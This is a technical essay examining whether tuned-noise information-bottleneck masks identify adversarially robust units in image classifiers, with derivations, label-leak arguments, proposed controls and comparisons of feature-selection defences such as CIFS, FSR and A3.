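Reversing the divergence changes which noise levels are penalized heavily. For channel 1, whose noise is seven times its inherent variation, the loss rises from 0.54 to 2.03 nats. At 100 times the inherent variation, it rises from 1.8 to 47.2 nats. In Kim and colleagues' version, the loss grows only with the logarithm of the noise variance, so very high noise adds little loss. With the reversed divergence, fewer units should end up with noise far above their own variation. Both papers present their formula as a form of the information bottleneck, so the bottleneck idea alone does not determine which units count as robust.

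Two details in Lyu and colleagues' paper need correcting before use. The final objective has a minus sign in front of both parts, so minimising it as printed would raise the losses they mean to lower. Their pseudocode also overwrites the input of softplus with its output, so the noise grows at every step even without a gradient. Starting from 0, σ becomes 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39 in the first three steps and reaches 5.3 after 200. Kim and colleagues avoid this by keeping σ⁻ separate.

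To check their scores, Lyu and colleagues split the 512 units into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half. Over a noiseless link, both halves separated the CIFAR-10 classes about equally well. When the noise was as strong as the signal, the high-scoring half separated them about as well as before, but the low-scoring half did much worse. They judged this from two-dimensional plots of the features, so the size of the gap is hard to state. The result supports using tuned noise levels to predict which units withstand random noise. The test used Gaussian radio noise, like the noise used for tuning, with no attacker choosing its direction.

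## What a large tolerated noise shows

IBA and the sorting procedure both find units that tolerate a lot of noise while the network still predicts "dog", but the two methods give these units opposite meanings. In IBA, a unit whose signal can be replaced by noise scores close to zero bits, and the low score implies that the prediction doesn't need the unit. Kim and colleagues call a unit robust if it tolerates more noise than the threshold, and they regard it as highly predictive. Either reading could be right, because the prediction would stay the same whether the later layers ignore the unit or use it in a way that noise doesn't disrupt.

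Which kind of unit ends up above the threshold depends on the objective. Kim and colleagues do not derive this dependence. The derivations below use only their formulas and assume at first that the tuning finds the best noise levels.

### More noise can raise the information loss

Replacing more of a signal with noise always lowers the information loss in IBA, but not always in the sorting procedure, because the procedure's reference distribution is centred on the photograph's own activations.

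The loss can therefore also fall below the information that a unit transmits. Take a channel whose activation varies across photographs with a variance of 4, and whose inherent variation is 1:

| Noise variance | Information passed on | Information loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.04 bits | 1.16 bits |
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 0.50 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 16 | 0.16 bits | 1.32 bits |

Raising the noise variance from 1 to 16 removes most of the information but increases the loss from 0 to 1.32 bits, because the loss term penalises any departure from the inherent variation, up or down.

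### Where the noise settles

Write s for a channel's noise variance σ² and v for its inherent variation σ_z². The channel's information loss is ½(v/s + ln(s/v) − 1), and its slope in s is (s − v)/(2s²). At the optimum, the slopes of the two parts of the objective cancel out:

slope of the expected prediction loss in s = (β/2)(v − s)/s².

If s is larger than v, the right-hand side is negative. The noise can therefore settle above the channel's inherent variation only if adding noise there lowers the prediction loss by making the label more likely, which is a stronger condition than leaving the prediction unchanged.

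If the later layers ignore the channel, noise in it doesn't change the prediction loss, so the left-hand side is zero and s equals v. The threshold T is the largest v in the layer, so s can't exceed T. The procedure therefore labels the channel non-robust, the same label it gives a channel in which a slight change ruins the prediction.

To see how far s moves from v, we need the slope on the left. A result known as Price's theorem, which Sklaviadis, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *A Stein Identity for q-Gaussians with Bounded Support*, extend to other distributions, gives it for Gaussian noise. The slope of an expected value in the variance is half the expected second derivative. Let h be this second derivative, the average curvature of the prediction loss along the channel. Then h/2 = (β/2)(v − s)/s², or

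hs² + βs − βv = 0.

With β = 0.3 and v = 1, the solutions are:

| Curvature h | Noise variance s | Effect of noise on the prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | Raises it strongly |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | Raises it slightly |
| 0 | 1 | None |
| −0.05 | 1.27 | Lowers it |

If h is below −0.075, the equation has no solution, and the noise keeps growing as long as the curvature stays that negative. In practice h changes with the noise in this channel and the others, so the table gives the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

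The formula also predicts that a larger β leaves fewer robust channels, because it moves every s closer to v. With h = −0.05, s falls from 1.27 at β = 0.3 to 1.06 at β = 1. Kim and colleagues do find that the number of robust channels falls steadily as β rises. They attribute this to how the bottleneck assigns information to each set, but the shift towards v would be enough to cause it.

### A limit on the number of robust channels

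If every channel's noise equals its inherent variation, the information loss is zero and only the prediction loss remains. The noise levels that minimize the total loss can't give a higher total than this setting. So β times their information loss, summed over all channels, is at most the prediction loss of this setting.

Suppose that loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of about one half for "dog". With β = 0.3, the 512 channels then share 0.69/0.3 = 2.3 nats of information loss. A channel with an inherent variation of 0.2 needs 0.36 nats to reach a threshold of 0.9, so at most six such channels can be robust. Even if the noise nearly destroyed the prediction and raised the loss to 5, only 45 could be robust.

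Channels whose inherent variation is already close to T need much less. At the optimum, a large robust set must therefore consist mostly of channels with high inherent variation. Plotting each channel's label against its inherent variation checks this. If hundreds of channels with low variation are labeled robust, the tuning has probably not reached the optimum.

### How noise can lower the loss

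It may seem odd that random values with a mean of zero could make a dog more recognisable. They can do so because of the nonlinear steps after the noise, above all the ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's value before the ReLU is 0, half the noisy values are negative and become 0, while the positive half gets through. The average output is therefore above zero. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general formula for a Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

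E[ReLU] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is the probability of a value below its argument. At μ = 0 the average is 0.4σ. At μ = 2 and σ = 1 it is 2.008, so the noise adds almost nothing to a strongly active unit. A silent unit at μ = −2 sends on 0.45 on average if σ is 3, although without noise it sends on nothing.

Smooth activation functions have the same effect wherever they curve. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which studies noise in weather-forecasting networks, calculates that the noise shifts a function's output on average by half the function's second derivative times the noise variance.

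For example, suppose a network has only two classes, and its output for "dog" leads its output for "cat" by 1. The prediction loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31. Two silent units have a value of 0 just before a ReLU. Unit D adds its output to the dog's lead, and unit C subtracts its output from that lead. Both units have an inherent variation of 1, and β is 0.3.

| | Unit D (favours "dog") | Unit C (favours "cat") |
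|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss without noise | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Prediction loss with noise variance 1 in this unit only | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Noise variance at the optimum | 1.17 | 0.65 |

With a threshold of 1, D is robust and C is non-robust. The two units have equally strong effects on the output, and neither is active in the photograph. But noise in D imitates evidence for a dog, while noise in C imitates evidence for a cat. If we tuned the noise for the label "cat" instead, the tolerated noise would be above the unit's inherent variation for C and below it for D.

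In this example the labels happen to match what an attacker could exploit. An attacker can't push D's output below zero, so D can't be used against the "dog" prediction, whereas switching on C would help to turn the prediction into "cat". The labels need not match for active units. If D were at 5, its ReLU would behave like a straight line under moderate noise, so its tolerated noise would drop below its inherent variation. D would then be labelled non-robust, even if no permitted change to the photograph could move it.

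Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of positions, also turns noise into a positive shift. VGG-16 applies it once more after its last convolutional layer. If four positions have the same activation and each receives its own noise, the largest of the four is on average 1.03σ above that activation. The shift raises active units too, so separate draws could make many channels that favour the label come out as robust. If all positions share one draw, they move together and pooling adds no shift. The paper doesn't specify how to draw the noise, so this choice could decide whether a channel counts as robust or brittle in VGG-16 as well.

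If the rest of the network is affine, meaning that it only computes weighted sums and adds constants, zero-mean noise can't lower the expected prediction loss, because the loss is a convex function of the network's outputs and an affine map preserves convexity. The noise in every channel then settles at or below the channel's own inherent variation, so no channel is classed as robust. This would happen in WideResNet-28-10 if the noise entered after the last ReLU, because only averaging and one linear layer follow. Moving the noise by a single step can therefore leave no channels classed as robust, even though the network's response to attacks hasn't changed.

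IBA's noise can also push the network towards the label. Schulz and colleagues observed that, after tuning, the network usually gives the label a probability close to 1. But IBA gives a low score to a unit it replaces with noise, whereas the sorting procedure would count the same effect as evidence that the unit is robust.

### When the tuning stops short

All this describes the optimum, which the published procedure may not reach. The procedure starts at a noise variance of 0.48 and runs for 200 steps. If T is below 0.48, every channel starts above the threshold, and the tuning has to lower a channel's noise before that channel can count as non-robust.

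An ignored channel's gradient comes only from the information loss and has no random part, so Adam can lower the noise variance from 0.48 to 0.0001 in about 50 steps. A channel that affects the prediction has a noisier gradient, because the procedure draws new noise at each step. If the random part of the gradient were about 20 times its steady part, 200 steps would lower the noise variance only to about 0.10. With a T of 0.05, the channel would then count as robust because the tuning was slow. This case is extreme, but averaging over several noise draws would rule it out with little extra compute.

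The starting point can matter even with a steady gradient. When h = −0.05, the equation has a second solution at 4.7, which is a tipping point. Noise that starts below it moves towards 1.27, and noise that starts above it grows. For a channel with v = 0.05 and h = −1, the stable value is 0.06 and the tipping point is 0.24. Noise that starts at 0.48 would therefore grow until the curvature changed, whereas a start below 0.24 would have led to 0.06.

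At β = 0, an ignored channel has no gradient, so its noise variance stays at its initial value of 0.48. Whether the channel counts as robust then depends only on whether the threshold T is below that value. Repeating the tuning from other initial variances, such as 0.05 and 2, would reveal which labels depend on the initial value.

### Tolerant because irrelevant

Another way to measure tolerance avoids the pull towards inherent variation. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, ask how far a single neuron's value must move before the predicted class changes. For a neuron that feeds directly into the outputs, the answer is a simple division:

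Δ = (output for the predicted class − output for the rival) / (neuron's weight for the rival − its weight for the predicted class).

If "dog" leads "cat" by 2, and the neuron has a weight of 0.6 for "dog" and −0.2 for "cat", the two classes become level when the neuron changes by Δ = 2/(−0.8) = −2.5. If the neuron comes after a ReLU and its value is 1, no input can lower it that far, because a ReLU's output can't go below 0.

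Suri and Evans tested this measure on the 512 neurons before the output layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked one neuron at a time, searching for image changes that would move it by Δ. In adversarially trained networks, attacks on more tolerant neurons succeeded less often, as expected, but only up to about the 400th neuron in order of increasing tolerance. The pattern failed for the remaining neurons because they hardly varied across the dataset, and their tolerances were so large that inputs were unlikely ever to change the neurons by that much.

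Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the most tolerant, barely changed accuracy or robustness. Many tolerant neurons were therefore dispensable, either because the network barely uses them or, as Suri and Evans suggest, because they are redundant. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3, so those neurons were useful. Pruning sensitive neurons did not work as a defence, because it never improved robustness while preserving accuracy, however many were removed.

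Any score based on tolerance alone has the same ambiguity. For a unit that tolerates a lot of noise, the swap test suggested for IBA can resolve it by replacing the unit's activations with those from another photograph. If the prediction holds with every replacement, the unit is either irrelevant to this photograph or redundant. If the prediction survives the noise but fails with some replacements, the unit matters but withstands random change.

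### Random noise and worst-case change

Even a unit that matters and withstands random noise may fail under attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for an affine classifier with d inputs, a change in a random direction typically switches the predicted class only when it is about √d times as large as the smallest change that can do so. The result holds approximately for curved class boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

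The second part of a cut network is a classifier whose inputs are the units. With 512 single activations, the factor √d is about 23, so a network can tolerate a lot of injected noise and still be very close to a misclassification.

An attacker doesn't need full control either. Fawzi and colleagues let the attacker pick the worst direction within a random subspace, a limited set of directions chosen by chance. If the subspace has m dimensions, the factor falls from √d to about √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the smallest harmful change within the subspace is about 10 times the smallest one possible in any direction, which may still be too small to notice in an image.

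*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes probabilistic robustness as a middle ground between average-case and worst-case performance: the prediction has to hold for most permitted changes, but not all. Tolerated noise is an average-case measure, and it averages over changes to activations, many of which no permitted change to the photograph could produce. According to *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), existing robustness measures often disagree fundamentally because each captures only part of the property. A channel can therefore have high tolerated noise and still fail under attack.

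How far an attacker can move each unit also matters. Suppose "dog" again leads "cat" by 1, and two units feed linearly into the outputs. Each unit has an inherent variation of 1, and β is 0.3.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the dog's lead per unit of movement | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tolerated noise, tuned one unit at a time | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Farthest an attacker can lower the unit | 2.5 | 0.3 |
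| Dog's lead after the attack | −0.25 | 0.70 |

B tolerates less noise because the output is more sensitive to B, so a ranking by tolerated noise marks B as more fragile. But an attacker can hardly move B, and the prediction remains "dog". The attacker can move A far enough to change the prediction to "cat", even though A tolerates more noise. A might, for instance, add up small contributions from thousands of pixels, the weakness that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

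The tuning can't detect this difference because it never uses the part of the network that determines how far A and B can move. If the inherent variation is the variance over positions, as in the pseudocode, the first part of the network affects the calculation only through its activations for the clean photograph. If we replaced it with one that produced the same activations for this photograph but very different ones when a few pixels changed, the noise levels and masks would stay the same, even though the new network would be much easier to attack.

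It is easy to measure directly how far an attack moves a unit. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (2019) defines the vulnerability of an internal feature as the difference between its activation on a clean image and on an attacked one. Some features still move much more than others in adversarially trained networks. But a unit can move a long way without affecting the prediction, so this measure alone doesn't show which units matter to the prediction.

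Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, test how the changes a real attack makes to individual channels affect the prediction. They run the clean and attacked versions of an image through the network, then replace selected channels in the clean representation with their attacked versions and measure the change in the output. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing 3 particular channels of the 16 in the first layer lowered accuracy by 98%, while most other sets of three had only a marginal effect. The same channels stood out under two attacks of a different kind, though the size of the effects differed.

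Coppola and Lee swapped channels in the first layer of ordinarily trained networks, so their numbers don't apply to the last layer of an adversarially trained one, but the swap works at any layer. For the dog photograph, we could attack the image with PGD, swap in the attacked version of each of the 512 channels in turn, and compare the damage with the channel's tolerated noise. Swapping small groups as well would find channels that do damage only in combination.

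## Testing the two sets under attack

Kim and colleagues tested each set of units as a whole, whereas Coppola and Lee measured the damage from individual channels. For each photograph, Kim and colleagues tuned the noise on the clean version with its correct label and kept the two resulting masks. They then attacked the photograph, computed the attacked version's channels, applied one mask at a time, and used the rest of the network to classify what remained. If the sorting works, the robust units should still give the correct class after an attack, and the non-robust units should not.

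They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a small change that puts a wrong class ahead of the correct one. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Network and data | Images | All units | Robust units | Non-robust units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 79.73 | 99.87 | 34.82 |
| | FGSM | 51.28 | 99.58 | 22.82 |
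| | PGD | 44.71 | 99.38 | 20.64 |
| | C&W | 40.32 | 99.85 | 13.66 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | Clean | 90.35 | 99.76 | 57.09 |
| | PGD | 48.92 | 97.91 | 32.18 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | Clean | 33.98 | 83.11 | 7.50 |
| | PGD | 16.13 | 77.59 | 4.69 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 82.56 | 98.66 | 44.67 |
| | PGD | 51.63 | 96.61 | 29.44 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that attacks leave the features in the robust units intact. They regard the non-robust units, which attacks easily manipulate, as the main cause of adversarial examples.

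The evidence for brittleness is weaker than the low figures in the last column suggest. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the non-robust units of VGG-16 lose 41% of their clean accuracy, while the full network loses 44%. Only C&W causes a clearly larger loss in the non-robust units (61%, against 49% for the full network). The test was also easy for the robust units, because every attack targeted the full network. An attack on the robust units alone might reduce their accuracy far more.

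### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The oddest figures in the table are for clean, unattacked images. The full VGG-16 misclassifies 20.27% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, while its robust units alone misclassify 0.13%, so masking corrects at least 99% of the network's mistakes.

A fixed mask only removes parts of the representation, so it can't add information about the photograph. The extra information must come from the choice of units, which the tuning made using the correct label. A mask over 512 units consists of 512 zeros and ones, more than enough to encode one of ten labels. IBA's noise also raised accuracy when Schulz and colleagues tuned it to the correct label.

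For example, suppose a dog looks somewhat like a cat, and four units add 1.0, 0.5, −1.2 and −0.9 to the dog's lead over the cat. The total is −0.6, so the network predicts "cat". A mask that keeps only the first two units gives the dog a lead of 1.5 and corrects the mistake, while one that keeps only the last two gives the cat a lead of 2.1. We can get either answer by choosing which units to keep, and neither choice shows that the units resist attack.

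At its optimum, the noise tuning tends to choose units this way, since only noise that makes the label more likely can move a unit into the robust set. The robust mask would then recover the label on both clean and attacked images, because Kim and colleagues tuned it before the attack and kept it fixed.

The size of the result also suggests a leak. Under PGD, the robust units of an ordinary-sized VGG-16 reach 99.38% accuracy, far above the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard. They couldn't reach this accuracy in deployment, where nobody supplies the label.

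Two-dimensional plots of the features have the same problem. The robust features of attacked images still form a separate cluster for each class, while the non-robust features overlap across classes. Since the label helps determine which units are zero, the pattern of zeros alone could produce clusters.

The robust set may still contain units that resist attack. The accuracy figures just can't separate that possibility from the effect of the label.

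### Why the remaining units give the attacker's class

Kim and colleagues then tuned the masks again, on the attacked photographs. Among the attacks that had succeeded, they counted how often the non-robust units alone gave the wrong class that the attacked network had predicted. This happened in 92.8% to 97.7% of cases on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, depending on the network and the attack, and in 55.7% to 65.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

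They take this as strong evidence that attacks work through the non-robust units. But if the tuning still uses the correct label, as their formula implies, much of the match would follow from simple arithmetic.

After its last convolution, WideResNet-28-10 processes each channel separately and then adds up the channels' contributions to each class. The outputs from the two sets therefore add up to the full network's output, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the photograph. If we ignore that constant, then

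attacker's class lead in the non-robust part = its lead in the full network + the correct class's lead in the robust part.

Suppose an attack on a photograph of a deer puts "frog" ahead of "deer" by 0.5, and the robust units alone put "deer" ahead by 2. The non-robust units must then put "frog" ahead by 2.5. If any mask recovers the correct label, the units it leaves out must favor the wrong one, whether or not they are brittle. The equation is only a rough guide for VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers after its convolutions.

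The arithmetic guarantees only that the attacker's class scores higher than the correct class. A third class could still score highest. This may be why the match is weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

In one of the paper's examples, the non-robust units of a clean deer photograph already predicted "frog", the class that three different attacks later produced. This could mean that non-robust units reveal where a network is vulnerable, but there is a simpler possible explanation. "Frog" may have been the network's second-ranked class for the image. Attacks tend to push an image into the nearest wrong class, and the units left after removing the evidence for "deer" would also favour "frog". Comparing the non-robust units' prediction with the full network's second-ranked class would show whether the masks add any information.

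Kim and colleagues also designed attacks that raise or lower the gradient on either set of units, and raising it on the non-robust set did the most damage.

### What happens as β changes

Kim and colleagues also tracked both accuracies in the sweep they used to choose β. As β increases, the accuracy of the robust units rises and then falls, while that of the non-robust units keeps rising. In some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the non-robust units overtake the robust ones after β = 5. The team's explanation is that when β is too high, the bottleneck fails to pick out robust units, which then end up in the non-robust set.

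A simpler explanation is the size of the sets. The number of robust units falls throughout the sweep, as the formula for the best noise level predicts, and a handful of units can't classify well, however robust they are. The non-robust set approaches the full network, so its accuracy should approach the full network's 79.73%.

Set size may also explain why the procedure fails in ordinarily trained networks, where far fewer units were classified as robust than as non-robust. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to these networks' reliance on brittle features.

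But an ordinary network can also be too confident for the procedure, because the prediction loss limits how many channels can count as robust. If a network still gives the label a probability of 99% when every channel's noise equals its inherent variation, its prediction loss is 0.01. At β = 0.3, the information loss across all its channels can then total only 0.03 nats. Few channels could count as robust, even if many of them resisted attack.

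### Controls that would settle the question

We can separate the effect of the label from real robustness by changing what the tuning has access to. Three controls give different results under the two explanations:

| Control | If the units themselves are robust | If the mask encodes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the mask for "truck" on a dog photograph | Robust units often still give "dog" | Robust units usually give "truck" |
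| Tune the mask on an attacked photograph for the network's own prediction | Robust units recover some correct classes | Robust units repeat the network's mistake |
| Use a mask tuned on a photograph of another class | Robust units still favour the correct class | Robust units drift towards the other class |

The wrong-label control tests the method by forcing an explanation for a label that doesn't match the image. If "truck" masks make the robust units predict "truck" for 99% of dog images, the original 99.87% is almost no evidence about dogs.

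Tuning for the network's own prediction is the fairest test of a possible defence, because that prediction is always available. VGG-16 is 44.71% accurate under PGD, so the robust units would have to do better than that. The test should also include an attacker who knows about the procedure and attacks the network with the masking in place.

To test how general the sets are, one could also average the noise levels over many training images, much as Lyu and colleagues do, and apply the resulting mask to all new photographs. That mask can't encode the label of any one test image, so if it kept accuracy high under attack, that would be good evidence for a stable set of robust units.

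We also need random masks of equal size, to separate the effect of which units are kept from the effect of how many. If the robust set for a photograph has 150 units, we should draw perhaps 20 random sets of 150 and compare their accuracy with the robust set's, then do the same for the 362 units left over. The non-robust units' 34.82% accuracy is meaningful only if random sets of that size do much better. This control can't detect a label leak, because a mask that encodes the label will also beat a random one.

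The 2021 paper reports none of these controls. They need no new training, only more runs of the 200-step tuning.

### Choosing units without the label

A deployed defence has to choose units using only the photograph, which an attacker may already have altered. Several groups have built modules that do this. None of the modules tunes noise on a frozen network, so their results are evidence about the general idea of suppressing or repairing brittle units rather than about the 2021 masks.

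Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), from 2021, attaches a small classifier to an internal layer. During training, CAS scales each channel by the classifier's weight for the correct label. After training, it uses the weights for the class the classifier predicts, so a wrong prediction makes it strengthen the wrong channels.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tried to make this choice less dependent on a single guess. They had noticed that attacks on adversarially trained networks still over-activate channels that count against the correct class, including about 150 of the 512 in one comparison. Their module, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), works in three steps:

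1. A small probe network reads the layer and makes a provisional prediction.
2. The module takes the probe's two highest class scores and computes how their sum would change if each channel's activation rose slightly. This is the channel's relevance, g.
3. It turns each relevance into a multiplier that is never negative, and multiplies the channel by it.

One version multiplies each channel by 1/(1 + e^(−10g)), where g is the channel's relevance, so a channel with relevance 0.3 keeps 95% of its strength and one with relevance −0.3 keeps 5%. The version that did best divides a fixed total among the channels and gives most of it to the most relevant ones.

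Using two classes matters because an attack often leaves the correct class in second place. Under PGD with 20 steps, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the correct class first for 46.62% of images and in the top two for 71.71%. When Yan and colleagues used only the top class, any attack that fooled the probe fooled the whole network. When they used the top two, an attack aimed at the probe left the probe right for 48.72% of images and the final prediction right for 54.96%. An attack that took both into account lowered the accuracy of the final prediction to 51.23%.

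Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023; not the Kim of the 2021 tests), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, object that switching off brittle activations also discards useful evidence. Their module, FSR, scores the robustness of each activation, so it can split a single channel between the two sets. A small network learns the scores, while another classifier checks whether the robust part leads to the correct class and the non-robust part to the most likely wrong one. A second small network learns to correct the non-robust part, and the module passes on both the robust and corrected parts. Once trained, FSR does not need a label to process an input.

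They tested the parts with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all of them. The network is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| What the module passes on | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Robust part only | 45.82% |
| Non-robust part only, uncorrected | 28.39% |
| Non-robust part only, corrected | 44.52% |
| Robust part and corrected part | 46.41% |

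An adversarially trained ResNet-18 without the module scored 44.11%. The network, the attack and the way of sorting differ from the 2021 tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But without the label, the robust part performs like a normal adversarially trained network, far below 99%. Adding the corrected part raises accuracy by another 0.59 percentage points.

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, cite the 2021 accuracy figures as a reason to discard non-robust channels. Their method trains the network with an extra loss that favours information about the label over information about the image. It estimates both with a statistical measure of dependence, because mutual information is hard to compute. It then removes the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer (about 26 of 512) that depend least on the label.

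This selection uses labels across many images, so it avoids the leak from a single label. But it measures how informative a channel is, and a brittle channel can be highly informative until someone attacks it. It also needs the special training. In a VGG-16 trained without adversarial examples, accuracy under PGD was 0.10% with no defence, 0.16% with the mask alone, 12.39% with the training loss alone, and 35.86% with both. In ResNet-18, using both gave only 5.37%.

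A module from June 2026 weakens channels instead of removing them. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, call it A3. It averages each channel over its positions, and a learned layer uses these averages to decide which channels belong to a mask. If s₁ is the total size of all activations and s₂ the total size of those in the mask, A3 computes

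f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).

It multiplies the channels in the mask by 1 − f and the others by f. For example, with s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, f is 0.67, so the masked channels keep 33% of their strength and the others keep 67%.

During training, A3 also computes a version with the sign reversed, which amplifies the channels. The training loss penalises the network when the weakened version of an attacked image does worse than the amplified version. After training, the network runs only the weakened version.

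### Why weak attacks flatter these modules

Gonçalves and colleagues compared four of the modules on the same task, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The figures are accuracies in percent, with the change from the baseline in brackets:

| Module | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| CAS | 50.02 (+0.90) | 43.40 (−0.88) |
| CIFS | 51.30 (+2.18) | 43.65 (−0.63) |
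| FSR | 51.45 (+2.33) | 45.92 (+1.64) |
| A3 | 58.66 (+9.54) | 47.28 (+3.00) |

All four modules seem to help under PGD. But under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS do slightly worse than using no module, and A3 loses more than two-thirds of its lead.

AutoAttack is harder to withstand because its attacks fail in different ways. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. Another searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The last, Square, uses no gradients and relies only on how the network's output changes when the image is altered.

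A module that selects units can make a gradient-based attack less effective. For instance, FSR's soft mask is close to 1/(1 + e^(−10r)) in use, where r is the unit's raw robustness score. At r = 1 the mask is almost exactly 1, and its slope is only about 0.0005. Lowering r to −1 would switch the unit off, but PGD follows the gradient, so with such a small slope it may never find this change, even if the change would fool the network. The problem is milder for scores near zero, where the slope is 2.5.

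An attack can also fail because it ignores the module's own prediction. When Yan and colleagues attacked a network with CAS using a PGD loss based only on the final output, accuracy was 88.45%. This was higher than the network's 86.73% on clean images, so the attack had failed. When they aimed the attack at one of the CAS modules, accuracy fell to 45.29%, below the 46.62% of the same network without CAS.

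Their attacks could vary the weight given to the module, which made their test of CIFS stricter than earlier ones. But their version of AutoAttack used only two attacks, on 2,000 images, and CIFS scored 46.20% to the baseline's 44.00%. CIFS scored slightly below the baseline in both the 2023 and 2026 comparisons, which used all four attacks.

IB-RAR has a similar weakness. When Xu and colleagues attacked its full training loss instead of the prediction loss alone, accuracy without adversarial training dropped from 35.86% to 15.38% after 10 steps, but was 22.64% after 100 steps. More steps should do at least as much damage, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the worst case. IB-RAR works better with adversarial training. It raised accuracy under ordinary 100-step PGD from 42.01% to 44.60%, and attacking the full loss did no additional damage.

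Gonçalves and colleagues checked A3 for misleading gradients. Accuracy fell when they allowed more attack steps or larger changes, and the gradient-based attacks did more damage than Square, as expected. These checks make a complete failure of the gradients unlikely. But with A3, accuracy is 11.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 4.8 points lower without it. AutoAttack targets only the final output, so an attack designed for A3 could reduce accuracy further.

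### How much of the gain comes from choosing units

A higher score under attack doesn't prove that suppressing brittle units caused the improvement, because these modules also change how the network trains. Gonçalves and colleagues switched A3 off after training and left everything else in place:

| A3 after training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens channels, as designed | 58.66% | 47.28% |
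| Switched off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Removes the masked channels completely | 51.02% | 46.55% |
| Keeps only the masked channels | 19.65% | 15.13% |

Under AutoAttack, the network keeps 2.44 of its 3.00 points of improvement with the module off, so most of the gain comes from the weights it learned alongside A3. Removing the masked channels is slightly worse than leaving them alone, so they still contribute something useful. Under PGD, the active module seems to add 7.1 points, which again shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of attack.

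Much of CIFS's advantage depends on when training stops, and stopping earlier would have achieved about as much as selecting channels. Long adversarial training makes a network overfit to the attacks in its training set. At the end of training, ResNet-18 was 44.72% accurate under 100-step PGD without CIFS and 48.70% with it. When Yan and colleagues compared the best stage of each run, accuracy was 49.47% without CIFS and 49.76% with it. For WideResNet-28-10, the best stage was more accurate without CIFS (54.17% against 52.03%).

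Changing the training method can also match the gains from these modules. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against the stability of predictions under small changes. In the 2026 comparison, it scored 46.98% under AutoAttack without any module. That was higher than FSR with standard adversarial training and 0.30 points below A3. Adding A3 to TRADES raised the score to 49.27%, so the two improvements partly add up.

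## Whether single units are the right thing to sort

The 2021 masks keep or remove whole channels. Doing so separates robust evidence from brittle evidence only if each channel holds mostly one kind. Tuned noise can find the split only if it can disturb one kind without the other. A network may not meet either condition, because it can store the same information along different axes.

### Rotating two units

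Suppose a layer holds two pieces of evidence about a photograph: u, which an attacker can hardly move, and v, which is easy to move. They vary independently, each with a variance of 1. In one network, unit 1 holds u and unit 2 holds v. In a second network, we rotate the axes by 45°:

unit 1 = (u + v)/√2, unit 2 = (u − v)/√2.

The next layer's weights can undo the rotation, so both networks compute the same function and are equally easy to attack. But independent noise on the two units, with variances s₁ and s₂, now adds variance (s₁ + s₂)/2 to both u and v, so no choice of s₁ and s₂ can give the robust piece more noise than the brittle one.

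We can put this through the formula for the sorting procedure's best noise level. Let β be 0.3, and let the prediction loss have a constant curvature of −0.05 along u and 1 along v. Each unit's curvature is then a mixture of the two that depends on the angle:

| Rotation | Noise variance, unit 1 | Noise variance, unit 2 | Robust units (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.27 | 0.42 | Unit 1 |
| 10° | 1.07 | 0.42 | Unit 1 |
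| 20° | 0.83 | 0.44 | None |
| 45° | 0.54 | 0.54 | None |

Beyond about 13°, the robust set is empty, although the layer still contains the robust evidence. A mask can't recover that evidence either. At 45°, if u is 2 and v is 1, and an attacker lowers v by 3, unit 1 falls from 2.12 to 0 and unit 2 rises from 0.71 to 2.83. Whichever unit the mask keeps, half of the attack's effect on the layer, measured in squared size, remains.

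IBA's ranking depends on the axes too. If "dog" depended only on u, IBA could give v a score of zero in the first network. At 45°, replacing either unit with noise would damage the signal from u.

Correlated noise would solve the two-unit problem. At 45°, giving both units a noise variance of 0.845 and a covariance of 0.425 restores the values 1.27 along u and 0.42 along v. For 512 channels, though, the tuning would have to fit 131,328 variances and covariances, instead of 512 variances, to one photograph. Using correlated noise would also mean sorting directions instead of units.

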